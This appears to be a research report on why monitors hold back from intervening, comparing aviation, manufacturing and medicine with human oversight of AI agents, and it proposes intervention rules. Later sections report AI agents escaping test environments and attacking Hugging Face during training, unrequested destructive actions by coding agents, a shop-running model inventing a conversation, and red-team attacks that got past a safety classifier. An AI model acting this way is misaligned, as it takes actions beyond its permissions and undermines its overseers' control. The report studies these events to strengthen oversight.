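| Judged the situation risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Expected the company to support a go-around (1 to 6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Company pressure to land influenced the decision (1 to 4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Pressure from peers or the profession influenced it (1 to 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Say the company reprimands go-arounds | 7% | 4% |
| Say the company reprimands unstable landings | 50% | 45% |

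Few pilots feared punishment for going around, and those who landed felt no more company pressure than those who didn't. The two groups differed most, by far, in how dangerous the approach seemed to them. In terms of the threshold model, most of the pilots who landed seem to have had a low estimate of *p*, not a high *K*. Colleagues mattered a little, since pilots who went around were about four times as likely to remember someone in the cockpit prompting them to do so.

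These answers are opinions about past events, and a pilot who landed safely has good reason to remember the approach as manageable. Pilots who went around were also about twice as likely to report a wet or icy runway or poor visibility, so some of them judged the risk to be higher because it was higher. Pilots were randomly assigned which kind of event to describe, but that couldn't make the events themselves alike. The random assignment also produced oddly unequal groups, with 16% of the whole sample describing a go-around and 36% a landing.

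Many pilots who landed thought the rule was unrealistic. They believed they could safely correct the speed down to 500 feet or even lower, and experience seldom proved them wrong. Their managers did little to change their minds. Of 128 airline managers who answered a separate survey, 55% said they didn't know how often their own crews complied. Those who gave an estimate averaged 34%, more than ten times the industry's rate. The sample probably made managers look better than they are, since most who opened the survey never finished it.

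Many airlines also set their monitoring software to flag an approach only if it breaks two or more criteria, although the rules require a go-around after one. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Curtis said at a 2014 safety summit that pilots who ignored the policy saw no disincentive and received no feedback.

Incentives may not be the whole explanation. *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots* (Singh, 2025) reviews research on the tendency to stay with a task instead of switching to a more urgent one. A pilot in this state is busy trying to land, and going around hardly occurs to her, so she continues without having weighed the risk and accepted it. She may see that the aircraft is too fast and still not ask herself whether to stop, which blurs the distinction between failing to notice a hazard and holding back.

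### Do no-fault policies work?

The British regulator wants airlines to assure crews that a go-around will be "supported and never penalised". This is sensible, but if only 3 to 7% of pilots think their company reprimands go-arounds, the assurance alone is unlikely to change much.

In 2015 the Canadian carrier Porter Airlines took broader steps to improve compliance. It used a no-fault policy, closer monitoring of flight data, and a new procedure for the last part of the approach. Under the old procedure, the pilot monitoring the instruments checked them silently at 500 feet, and the only call available was "go around". Under the new one, that pilot had to say at 500 feet and again at 100 feet either that the approach was stable or what was wrong with it. Gronlund reports in *Reporting and Analyzing Data Equals Positive Safety Outcomes* that go-arounds rose from 0.75 to 1.73 per 1,000 flights.

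This is a large change in behaviour, but Porter had no comparison group and introduced all its changes at once, so the no-fault policy may have contributed a lot or nothing. The rate also includes go-arounds for any reason, such as an aircraft still on the runway. Air Canada's *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)* describes how the airline instead made its rule less strict. Crews still aim to be stable at 500 feet, but they now have until 200 feet to correct a problem before they must go around.

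Air Canada reports 74% fewer unstable approaches continued to landing, though the rates it lists (1.10 in 2019 and 0.36 later) imply 67%. Some of this improvement must come from the new definition, because an approach that becomes stable at 300 feet used to break the rule and no longer does. But the airline also recorded 78% fewer aircraft well above the correct flight path and 80% fewer landing too fast, and those measures don't depend on how "unstable" is defined. The pandemic might have helped, though, since Air Canada made the change just as air traffic collapsed, and crews have less reason to rush an approach when traffic is light.

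A controlled experiment could distinguish between these explanations. *Go Around Decision-Making & Execution Project* (Smith, 2018) describes the design of one, in which 30 crews flew 300 simulated approaches, some with the existing procedures and others with versions of the new calls. But the results Smith presented were mainly crews' favourable opinions and one airline's figures from before and after the change.

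There is a good argument for Air Canada's less demanding rule. Crews report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits, so requiring one for every small deviation creates some danger. Crews may also have more respect for a rule they consider reasonable. But neither point justifies relaxing the rule again and again until it matches what crews already do. Blajev and Curtis mention a couple of airlines whose compliance approaches 100%, but those airlines spoke off the record, so outsiders can't learn what they did differently.

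### Toyota's cord

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a defect or falls behind pulls a cord. This alerts the team leader with a light and a tune, but the line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that worker's station. If the leader can solve the problem by then, a second pull cancels the alarm. Otherwise, that section of the line stops. Most pulls therefore don't stop the line, and the worker doesn't have to decide alone whether a loose bolt is worth halting production.

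Toyota and General Motors tested the system at NUMMI, a joint plant they opened in California in 1984. They hired most of its workers from a GM factory on the same site that had been notorious for absenteeism and strikes. *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), by James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos, compared NUMMI with GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and Toyota's own plant at Takaoka. Assembling a car took 19 hours of labour at NUMMI, 31 at Framingham and 16 at Takaoka. Cars from NUMMI and Takaoka had 45 defects per 100, while those from Framingham had 130.

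These measurements of output and quality show that letting workers stop the line doesn't have to ruin productivity. But NUMMI also had new work teams, better-organised suppliers and a promise to avoid layoffs, and a comparison of three plants can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the cord.

Installing a cord doesn't mean people will pull it. In 2007, Steve Schifferes of the BBC reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while those at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. He attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. This is a journalist's comparison of two plants, but differences in plant size or parts quality can't explain a thousandfold gap.

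Toyota's managers would have worried about a plant with only two pulls a week, as Ford's had, because they assumed there were always problems to find. Ranking the plants by fewest interventions, as commentators ranked California's self-driving companies, would have put Ford far ahead, with a thousandth as many as Toyota.

### Anaesthetists and surgeons

Doctors use the term "production pressure" for pressure to put speed or output ahead of safety. In 1994 David Gaba and two colleagues published a survey of it among anaesthetists in California. They wrote to a random sample of 647, and 47% replied. Among those who replied, 49% had seen pressure on an anaesthetist compromise a patient's safety. About 30% reported strong or intense pressure from surgeons to proceed with a case they wanted to cancel, and 20% agreed that cancelling might jeopardise their future work with the surgeon.

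People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But even if none of the people who didn't reply had ever seen pressure compromise a patient's safety, 23% of the whole sample had. The survey measured opinions and memories, so it can't show how many anaesthetists went ahead with an operation they should have stopped, or how many patients suffered as a result.

Later work hasn't filled that gap. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) sponsored a survey of trainee anaesthetists that found similar pressures, but few trainees replied and the effect on patients remained unclear, according to the foundation. APSF's *Production Pressure and Anesthesia Professionals* describes the threat as "unyielding" after more than 20 years of attention.

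Much of the pressure came from the anaesthetists themselves, who gave high ratings to their wish to get on with surgeons and to avoid delaying cases. Even if a hospital promised never to discipline anyone for cancelling an operation, an anaesthetist would still have to work with the same surgeon the next morning. Safety drivers who work every day with the engineers whose software they interrupt may feel similar pressure.

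### Fewer injuries or fewer reports?

Some employers pay bonuses to workers or teams that report few injuries. Suppose a factory recorded 80 injuries a year before introducing a bonus and 40 a year after. The drop could mean that injuries halved, or that 100 people were hurt each year throughout and the share who reported it fell from 80% to 40%.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reviewed the research on safety incentive programmes in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) and found only six studies. Two of them examined whether the programmes affected reporting, and neither found a relationship. The experts and industry officials GAO consulted still suspected that rewards for low injury rates discouraged reports. Safety+Health's *OSHA needs to improve incentive program policies, GAO says* repeated that warning but did not mention the two studies'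 results.

GAO estimated from a survey that 25% of manufacturers had an incentive programme, according to ECRI's summary, *GAO Report* (2012). About 22% of manufacturers rewarded low injury rates and 14% rewarded behaviour such as suggesting improvements, so at least 11% did both.

Two surveys of workers suggest that underreporting is widespread, though not mainly because of bonuses. In the late 1990s, Glenn Pransky and colleagues surveyed roughly 100 industrial workers doing similar jobs. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30% said that one had made them miss work or restricted what they could do. Hester Lipscomb and colleagues surveyed 1,020 apprentice carpenters in 2013. Reporting was 50% less common where employers disciplined people for getting hurt, while reward programmes made little difference. Both studies relied on workers'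 own accounts, but these can include injuries missing from company records.

Incentives can also make work safer. In a 1978 study by Judith Komaki and colleagues, observers at a bakery recorded how often employees did their jobs safely. The researchers explained which practices were safe and posted a graph of the results, and supervisors praised good performance. Safe practices rose from 70% to 96% in one department and from 78% to 99% in the other. When the feedback stopped, the rates fell to 71% and 72%, which is strong evidence that the feedback caused the improvement. Because observers watched the work directly, employees couldn't improve the figures by keeping quiet about injuries.

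For years, miners at two American open-pit mines earned trading stamps if they and their work groups avoided injuries that kept them off work, or if the mine adopted their safety suggestions. They lost stamps for injuries, damaged equipment and failing to report an accident. Denise Fox and colleagues reported in 1987 that both mines had far fewer days lost to injury and much lower injury costs, and that the savings greatly exceeded the cost of the stamps. A group reward does put pressure on an injured miner to stay silent, but this scheme also penalised silence, and serious injuries such as a broken leg are hard to hide.

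### The right to stop work

In the energy industry, many employers give everyone on site "stop-work authority". *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (Sallman and Engler, 2022), a guide from the United Steelworkers union, defines this as workers' right to stop unsafe work until someone has investigated the hazard and dealt with it. The guide draws on a process that the union and managers developed at Shell's refinery and chemical plant in Norco, Louisiana. The industry also treats stopping unsafe work as a duty. The American Petroleum Institute's *Stop Work Authority* tells workers to stop if they think conditions or behaviour are unsafe. US rules have required stop-work authority on offshore installations since 2013.

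Reliable figures on how often workers use stop-work authority are hard to find, and a count of stoppages would mean little without an estimate of how often workers saw a reason to stop but carried on. One critic quoted by Safety+Health argues that frequent use is a sign of a larger problem, and that the policy can wrongly shift responsibility from the employer to the workers. Toyota's experience suggests that rare use can be a worse sign. Both views can be right if a Toyota worker pulls the cord for help with a loose bolt, while a refinery worker who stops a job is the last person able to prevent an explosion.

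Most of the evidence about what deters workers comes from interviews and surveys. In ten focus groups, workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry described what helped and hindered them when a task seemed unsafe. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, observed crews at an Australian water utility. They questioned the usual view that a worker either speaks up or stays silent. A crew that waits for better equipment, or does the job in a different order, may have avoided the danger without anybody declaring a stop. Formal records would not show this, so the crew would look less cautious than it is.

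Accident investigations show that workers with the authority to stop work may not use it even when the danger is serious. In August 2012, staff at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, spent about two hours trying to deal with a leaking pipe. Everyone at the scene had stop-work authority, but the unit kept running. The pipe then ruptured, and a cloud of flammable vapour engulfed 19 employees, who all escaped. The vapour caught fire, and about 15,000 people in the area later sought medical care. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's own surveys had shown employees becoming less willing to use their stop-work authority between 2008 and 2010.

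The Deepwater Horizon crew had the same right. In a survey weeks before the drilling rig exploded in April 2010, 46% of those questioned thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey measured opinion, so it doesn't show that fear kept anyone quiet on the night of the explosion, but it does show that workers can have a formal right and still doubt that all their colleagues feel free to use it.

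### Which findings apply to monitors of AI systems?

The multitask result is the safest to apply to AI oversight, because it requires little more than a measured duty, an unmeasured one and a worker who responds to rewards. But the size of the effect doesn't carry over, because nobody has run an experiment like the one in the Chinese factories on people who supervise AI. Many monitors may also feel the pressure only through their managers, since Chu and colleagues found no Chinese company that scored its safety drivers on takeovers.

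In the go-around survey, pilots usually landed even though they had permission to abandon the landing, expected support and rarely feared a reprimand. The same could be true of almost any monitor, so a company can't show that its safety drivers intervene in time just by pointing out that it has never disciplined one for braking. It has to look at what they did when the car misbehaved.

The 3% rate is only an analogy. Pilots have numerical limits to check their instruments against, and they have practised the alternative. A person monitoring an AI system often has neither advantage, which could make her slower to act, or quicker if she finds the system hard to predict. Pilots are also aboard the aircraft, while a remote operator or a person who approves an agent's actions from a desk has much less to fear from a bad outcome.

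Toyota's system works because a worker can raise a doubt before deciding to stop, and a colleague arrives within a minute. An AI agent can often wait that long, but there is no time to wait when a car is heading for a cyclist, so the cord is a useful model for safety drivers only when they raise concerns between drives. The anaesthetists' survey has a similar limit, since an anaesthetist usually decides whether to cancel before the patient is unconscious. That decision is more like a test manager's choice about whether to send out a car with a known fault than a driver's decision to brake.

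A more worrying difference from injury bonuses is that a safety driver who wants to keep an intervention off the record has to let the dangerous situation continue, while a worker who hides a sprained wrist only makes the record of a past injury inaccurate.

The people who run a field trial also often want to know what the system will do next, which gives them a reason to discourage stopping that the employers in these studies didn't have. An airline learns nothing useful from seeing how an unstable approach ends, and Toyota doesn't want to know what happens to a car with a missing bolt.

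## Trials of AI agents in real work

Like Tesla's engineers, companies that test AI agents on real work want to see what the system will do next. They also have a commercial reason to want few interruptions, because an agent that needs constant supervision saves its supervisor little time.

### Approving, watching and interrupting

The person overseeing an agent can approve each step beforehand, or read the log while the agent runs and interrupt if something looks wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, allows both. It originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file.

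Checking each request takes time even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a programmer runs four agents, and each asks for permission every two minutes, for a total of 120 requests an hour. Reading them properly, at 20 seconds each, would take her 40 minutes of every hour, while approving them unread, at a second each, would take two minutes. In the threshold model, *K* is the cost of intervening, but here most of that cost is the time she spends reading before she knows whether there is anything to stop.

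Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai who usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. He goes back to reviewing each step when the agent's work affects other teams. Kai seems to take more care when other people could be harmed, whereas a safety driver's own *H* can leave out most of the harm to a cyclist.

Harm from an agent may also appear long after the mistake that causes it. A car that drifts towards a cyclist hits him within seconds, but an agent might delete a backup on Monday that nobody needs until Friday, or write a security flaw that an attacker finds a year later. A run that ends without visible trouble is therefore weak evidence that nobody needed to intervene. However, the delay often leaves time to restore a file before anyone misses it.

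Approving steps one at a time works badly when the harm comes from many steps together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited number of staff a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. The trial was useful even though it was interrupted, as Waymo's disengagements were when they became test situations.

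### Long runs as a sign of progress

AI companies now advertise how long their agents can work alone. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that frequent requests for approval meant users couldn't start a large task "and walk away". In auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each action in place of the user.

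Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans in August. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) promised "longer-running autonomous work" and reported that business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), though these customers may already have been more productive. Nuro, which recently removed the safety drivers from its robotaxis, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight.

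Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of a turn in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping, and only one in a thousand lasts longer than the 99.9th percentile. The median turn lasted 45 seconds and hardly changed, according to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises the study.

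Like miles per intervention, the length of a run depends on the person as well as the system. Anthropic found that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumping when it released a new model. It concluded that users were gradually coming to trust the agent, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Both conclusions are plausible. But if trust alone can lengthen runs, the figure can double while the software stays the same. A slow agent would also score well, because it takes longer to do the same work.

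METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead estimates the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Anthropic compared its own figure with a METR estimate of about five hours. METR's estimate is better evidence of ability because it doesn't rise when users stop watching.

Anthropic's study also found that interventions by its own staff fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions alone could mean that employees had become less careful. The higher success rate makes it more likely that the agent had improved, although both could be true.

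### What experienced users do

New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But Blockchain News reported that experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

Anthropic attributes the rise in interruptions to a change in how people oversee the agent as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when needed. This would be a sensible use of limited attention, and the rise is evidence against the simplest worry, that people just stop watching.

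But users who review each action have many more opportunities to stop the agent than users who approve everything automatically. Suppose each of 100 turns contains ten actions that need permission. A user who reviews all 1,000 actions, refuses 30 of them (3%) and interrupts five turns stops the agent 35 times. A user who approves everything automatically and interrupts nine turns stops it nine times, about a quarter as often, despite interrupting nearly twice as many turns.

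The totals don't show which user prevented more harm. The first user may have refused 30 trivial actions, while the second may have stopped nine harmful ones. People also interrupt an agent to add information or because they have changed their minds. A user who checks the log every ten minutes may also interrupt too late, after the agent has deleted a file.

Experience may not have caused all of the change. People who distrust agents are less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the change may reflect users giving it more independence in the settings as they learned what it could do.

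### How often people approve

Anthropic reported in early 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August the figure was 97%. In *The human in the loop illusion*, the newsletter Resilient Cyber took the 93% figure as an admission that human review was not working as designed.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. If one request in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.5% of requests. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands. But people may also reject a plan because they want something different, and they have less reason to care about a command that lists files.

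An experiment described in Anthropic's August announcement provides much better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in what they knew was a coding study. They also knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

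The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers had approved 800 of those, and they refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed.

These were probably failures to notice, since the testers had no manager who disliked refusals. But they may have wanted to finish quickly, and the published results don't include their reasons. A programmer working on her own code has more to lose than the testers, whose *H* was low, so she might do better. However, people usually take more care when they know somebody is evaluating them.

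Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

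For many users, the realistic alternative to the classifier is no review at all. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the cause "approval fatigue".

Fatigue and reluctance to annoy colleagues don't affect a classifier. But the company that builds it chooses how readily it blocks an action, and that company also wants long runs. Anthropic has published some checks on how it set its classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, devised attacks to get past the classifier, which still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks were much more malicious than anything the agent would normally do, so the miss rate in ordinary use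 may be lower.

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge a run that has already gone wrong several times and that they may not have been following. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves before important changes to live systems.

### Project Vend

Most people who use Claude Code are trying to get work done, so their interruptions are a by-product of that work. Anthropic's Project Vend was closer to a deliberate test. For about a month in spring 2025, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, helped run the trial, and its staff restocked the shelves.

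People corrected Claudius in conversation. One employee questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up about 99% of its customers. Claudius announced it would end the discounts but offered them again within days. It also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. At the end of March it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Employees pointed out that an AI model could not do this.

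Nobody closed the shop over any of these errors, which was reasonable because the trial could lose little more than some money and the staff had good reason to see what would happen. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800, and Anthropic concluded it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

That headline result reflected only some of the human help. Claudius's instructions said that Andon Labs charged by the hour for physical work but answered questions free, so the shop's balance fell when staff restocked it but not when they gave advice. Anthropic described several corrections but did not say how many there were in total or estimate what the shop would have lost without them.

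This omission mattered little while the shop was failing, since extra help could only have made a bad result look better. It matters more for the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. With newer models and better tools, the shop rarely had a week when it lost money. But the agents had also favored a contract to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery, until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. The accounts would not show that intervention, because the trouble it prevented never happened. The improved profits therefore reflect the work of both the agents and the people around them.

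### Targets for using AI

Employers can also influence oversight by setting targets for how much their staff use AI. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking whether they did. It also described a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service in December 2025, after engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes without the normally required approval from a second person.

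Amazon blamed the engineer's permissions, which were broader than intended, and said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The report does not show that the target caused anyone to skip a review. A developer could meet the target by using AI on one afternoon and checking every line. A target for the amount of AI-written code would put more pressure on review, because checking takes time that developers could use to produce more code.

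There appears to be no documented case of an employer telling staff not to interrupt an AI agent, or criticising them for interrupting one. The nearest evidence is of people who themselves wanted fewer interruptions, such as the engineers in Anthropic's customer account who "hated babysitting approval prompts". Managers have little need to discourage interruptions if staff are already switching the prompts off.

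This absence is only moderately reassuring. The pressure on safety drivers became public because journalists and researchers interviewed them, and they have interviewed people who oversee agents much less. The available data also come mostly from the companies that sell the agents, which can count how often a user clicked "approve" but can't tell whether she was worried about a deadline.

### Who can halt a large run?

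Interrupting Claude Code sets a programmer back a few minutes, but stopping the training of a leading model can delay a whole company, and someone senior usually has to accept that delay. Agents act during training too, though it is not a field trial in the ordinary sense. In 2026, some of OpenAI's agents reached real systems outside the company during training.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it also described a new rule for its most serious alerts. The safety, security and research teams all receive the alert, and if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

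This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. An employee who pauses a run after half an hour of uncertainty has followed instructions, so she should have less to fear from a colleague whose experiment she spoiled. In the threshold model, the rule lowers *K*.

On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody halted the run manually until two and a half hours later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the stop came about two hours late. That would count as a missed intervention, but the published timeline doesn't show that anyone held back to protect the run. Staff may have been investigating, or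 may have believed the automatic shutdown had worked.

OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company would resume only after confirming the fix and attacking its own system again to test it. OpenAI also abandoned the run in which the incident happened and planned to start a new one.

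During the pause, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that no leading reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. A monitor normally has to justify stopping a run, but under this requirement the run would stop unless someone had justified continuing it.

OpenAI has since described a faster way to stop its models. According to its *Control Room*, a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it also halts output if the system itself breaks down. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the stop works on the computers that run the models. It therefore doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function into her own program.

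This should prevent a repeat of the failed shutdown, but the 35 seconds only covers the time from the decision to shut down to the halt. On 20 September, 18 minutes passed before anyone acknowledged the problem. A faster switch saves very little time if people hesitate for two hours before using it.

OpenAI described its September pause as a competitive disadvantage but has not publicly estimated its cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In August, it had said that its new security work caused "great cost and delays". Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models.

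News reports attribute the pause to the company without naming the person who ordered it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company makes such decisions in general. According to 日本時事新聞, an internal safety advisory group may review decisions at each stage, and a safety and security committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation oversees them. These bodies are somewhat separate from the researchers who want the run to continue, but less so than a data monitoring committee is from a drug company.

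Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it and the company had not yet started the run. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main reasons were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

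Technical progress may slip by much less time than the delay lasts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought his group's model slightly understated the effect. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the later run with better methods. The estimate comes from a forecasting model and can't be checked yet. It also leaves out the sales Anthropic might lose if a competitor releases a better model first.

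Lifland expected more from another of Amodei's commitments. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland's group estimated that if Anthropic kept this up throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks.

Anthropic made these decisions itself and can reverse them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejected a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". But he also proposed laws that would let the government, which has no stake in a training run, block a run or a release that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

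## How to design intervention rules and measures

Before a field trial starts, a company can remove much of the pressure on its monitors by deciding who may stop the system, who evaluates the monitors, where dangerous tests take place, how many runs to schedule, what to count, and when to pause the whole trial. Nobody appears to have tested a complete set of such rules, so the case for them rests on evidence about individual rules.

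### Stopping at the first doubt

A monitor should be free to stop the system as soon as she has a doubt, without justifying it first. Reviewers can later ask what she saw, because engineers need to know, but nobody should make her defend the decision. This rule addresses the problem at Tesla, where supervisors told Project Rodeo drivers that they had taken over too soon. In the threshold model, the rule lowers *K*, the burden that intervening places on the monitor.

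European law already gives test subjects a similar freedom. Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, which governs tests of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions, they may withdraw "without any resulting detriment and without having to provide any justification". A company could put the same words in its monitors' contracts.

A promise not to discipline operators for stopping has to cover every reason for stopping. According to the NTSB, Uber reminded managers in a February 2018 email that operators who felt too tired to drive would not be disciplined. That was a good rule, but it did not cover an alert operator who was unsure whether to take over.

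Permission to take over isn't enough, since most airline pilots expect support for abandoning an unstable approach but land anyway. The company should therefore also list a few errors after which the driver must take over, such as crossing a lane line or running a red light.

The downside is that there are more interventions to review. If each review takes ten minutes, an extra 100 take about 17 hours. With an AI agent, the company can also make stopping less disruptive for the monitor by saving the agent's work so that she can resume it with one click.

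### Who appraises the monitor

The people who need the data should not decide a monitor's pay, shifts or future. Uber did something similar after its fatal crash by moving operational safety into a separate department.

An automated minibus trial in Oxfordshire in 2023 had a partial separation of this kind. First Bus supplied the six safety operators, all experienced bus drivers, while Fusion Processing developed the driving system and trained the operators. Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024), in *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, report that the operators learned where the bus was likely to brake heavily or swerve and sometimes took over before it did, mainly to keep passengers comfortable and the service on time. As bus drivers, they had a reason to intervene early that most safety drivers don't have.

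The two services ran for twelve weeks without a safety incident or near miss. This is weak evidence for separation, because the trial was small and the researchers relied on interviews instead of measuring how quickly the operators took over. The operators' employer, First Bus, was also not neutral, since it led the project and looked for drivers with a positive attitude to it.

Separating monitors from engineers can also leave the monitors ignorant of the system. The Oxfordshire operators disagreed about what the bus could do, even though Fusion's experts were often aboard and talked to them. Flower and colleagues suggest that having experts present after training might give operators a more accurate understanding of the system. So engineers should be free to talk to monitors as much as they like, as long as somebody else appraises the monitors.

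### Where late intervention belongs

Engineers who want to see what happens after a car's first error should use a closed track or a simulator. Under the November 2023 version of the UK government's code for automated vehicle trials, companies should not rely on public roads to test the full range of situations their cars must handle. Project Rodeo's critical intervention team could have followed this rule and done much the same work with dummies.

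On a test track, engineers can stage the same drift of a car towards a dummy cyclist twenty times in an afternoon, changing the speed or lighting each time. They might wait months for it to happen twice on public roads. But a track costs money, and the company won't learn from track tests how the car recovers from errors nobody thought to stage.

The plan should also specify in advance which conditions are unsuitable for testing. TRL's *SMLL Abridged Safety Case for automated public road trials London* required a trial in Greenwich to pause whenever it went outside the conditions its vehicle was designed for. With a rule like this, the safety driver doesn't have to argue about whether the rain is heavy enough to stop testing.

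### Scheduling the interruptions

Suppose a company needs 1,000 complete runs and expects monitors to interrupt 15% of them. If it schedules 1,000 starts, it will finish about 150 runs short, and every interruption will make the team later. It should schedule

1,000 / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 1,177 starts.

This gives only about a 50% chance of reaching 1,000, because the number of interruptions varies. If interruptions are independent, 1,200 starts raise the chance to about 95%. The interruption rate is also a guess until the trial begins. At 25%, the company would need 1,334 starts to expect to reach 1,000, so it should revise the schedule after the first few weeks instead of asking monitors to interrupt less often.

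The extra starts cost money, but they keep a single intervention from threatening a deadline. They don't remove informative censoring, so the company still has to include the interrupted runs in its analysis and use resimulation to estimate how they would have ended.

### The missed rate

Miles per intervention rewards monitors for holding back, so a trial needs a measure that doesn't. After each intervention, reviewers can decide whether it was necessary or precautionary. They can also search the logs for missed interventions, such as a near collision or a red light that the car ran while the driver did nothing. The missed rate is then

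missed rate = missed / (missed + necessary).

The denominator is the number of situations that required an intervention. An intervention that came too late counts as missed. Suppose two teams each drive 20,000 miles with the same software, and each encounter 20 situations that require an intervention.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary interventions | 18 | 12 |
| Precautionary interventions | 42 | 8 |
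| Missed interventions | 2 | 8 |
| Miles per intervention | 333 | 1,000 |
| Missed rate | 10% | 40% |

Team B looks three times better by miles per intervention, but it missed four times as many dangerous situations. Its drivers can't improve their miss rate by waiting longer to intervene.

With only 20 situations, the figures are rough. The 95% range is about 1 to 32% for Team A and 19 to 64% for Team B. The company should therefore combine several months of data before drawing conclusions, and shouldn't use the rate to rank individual drivers.

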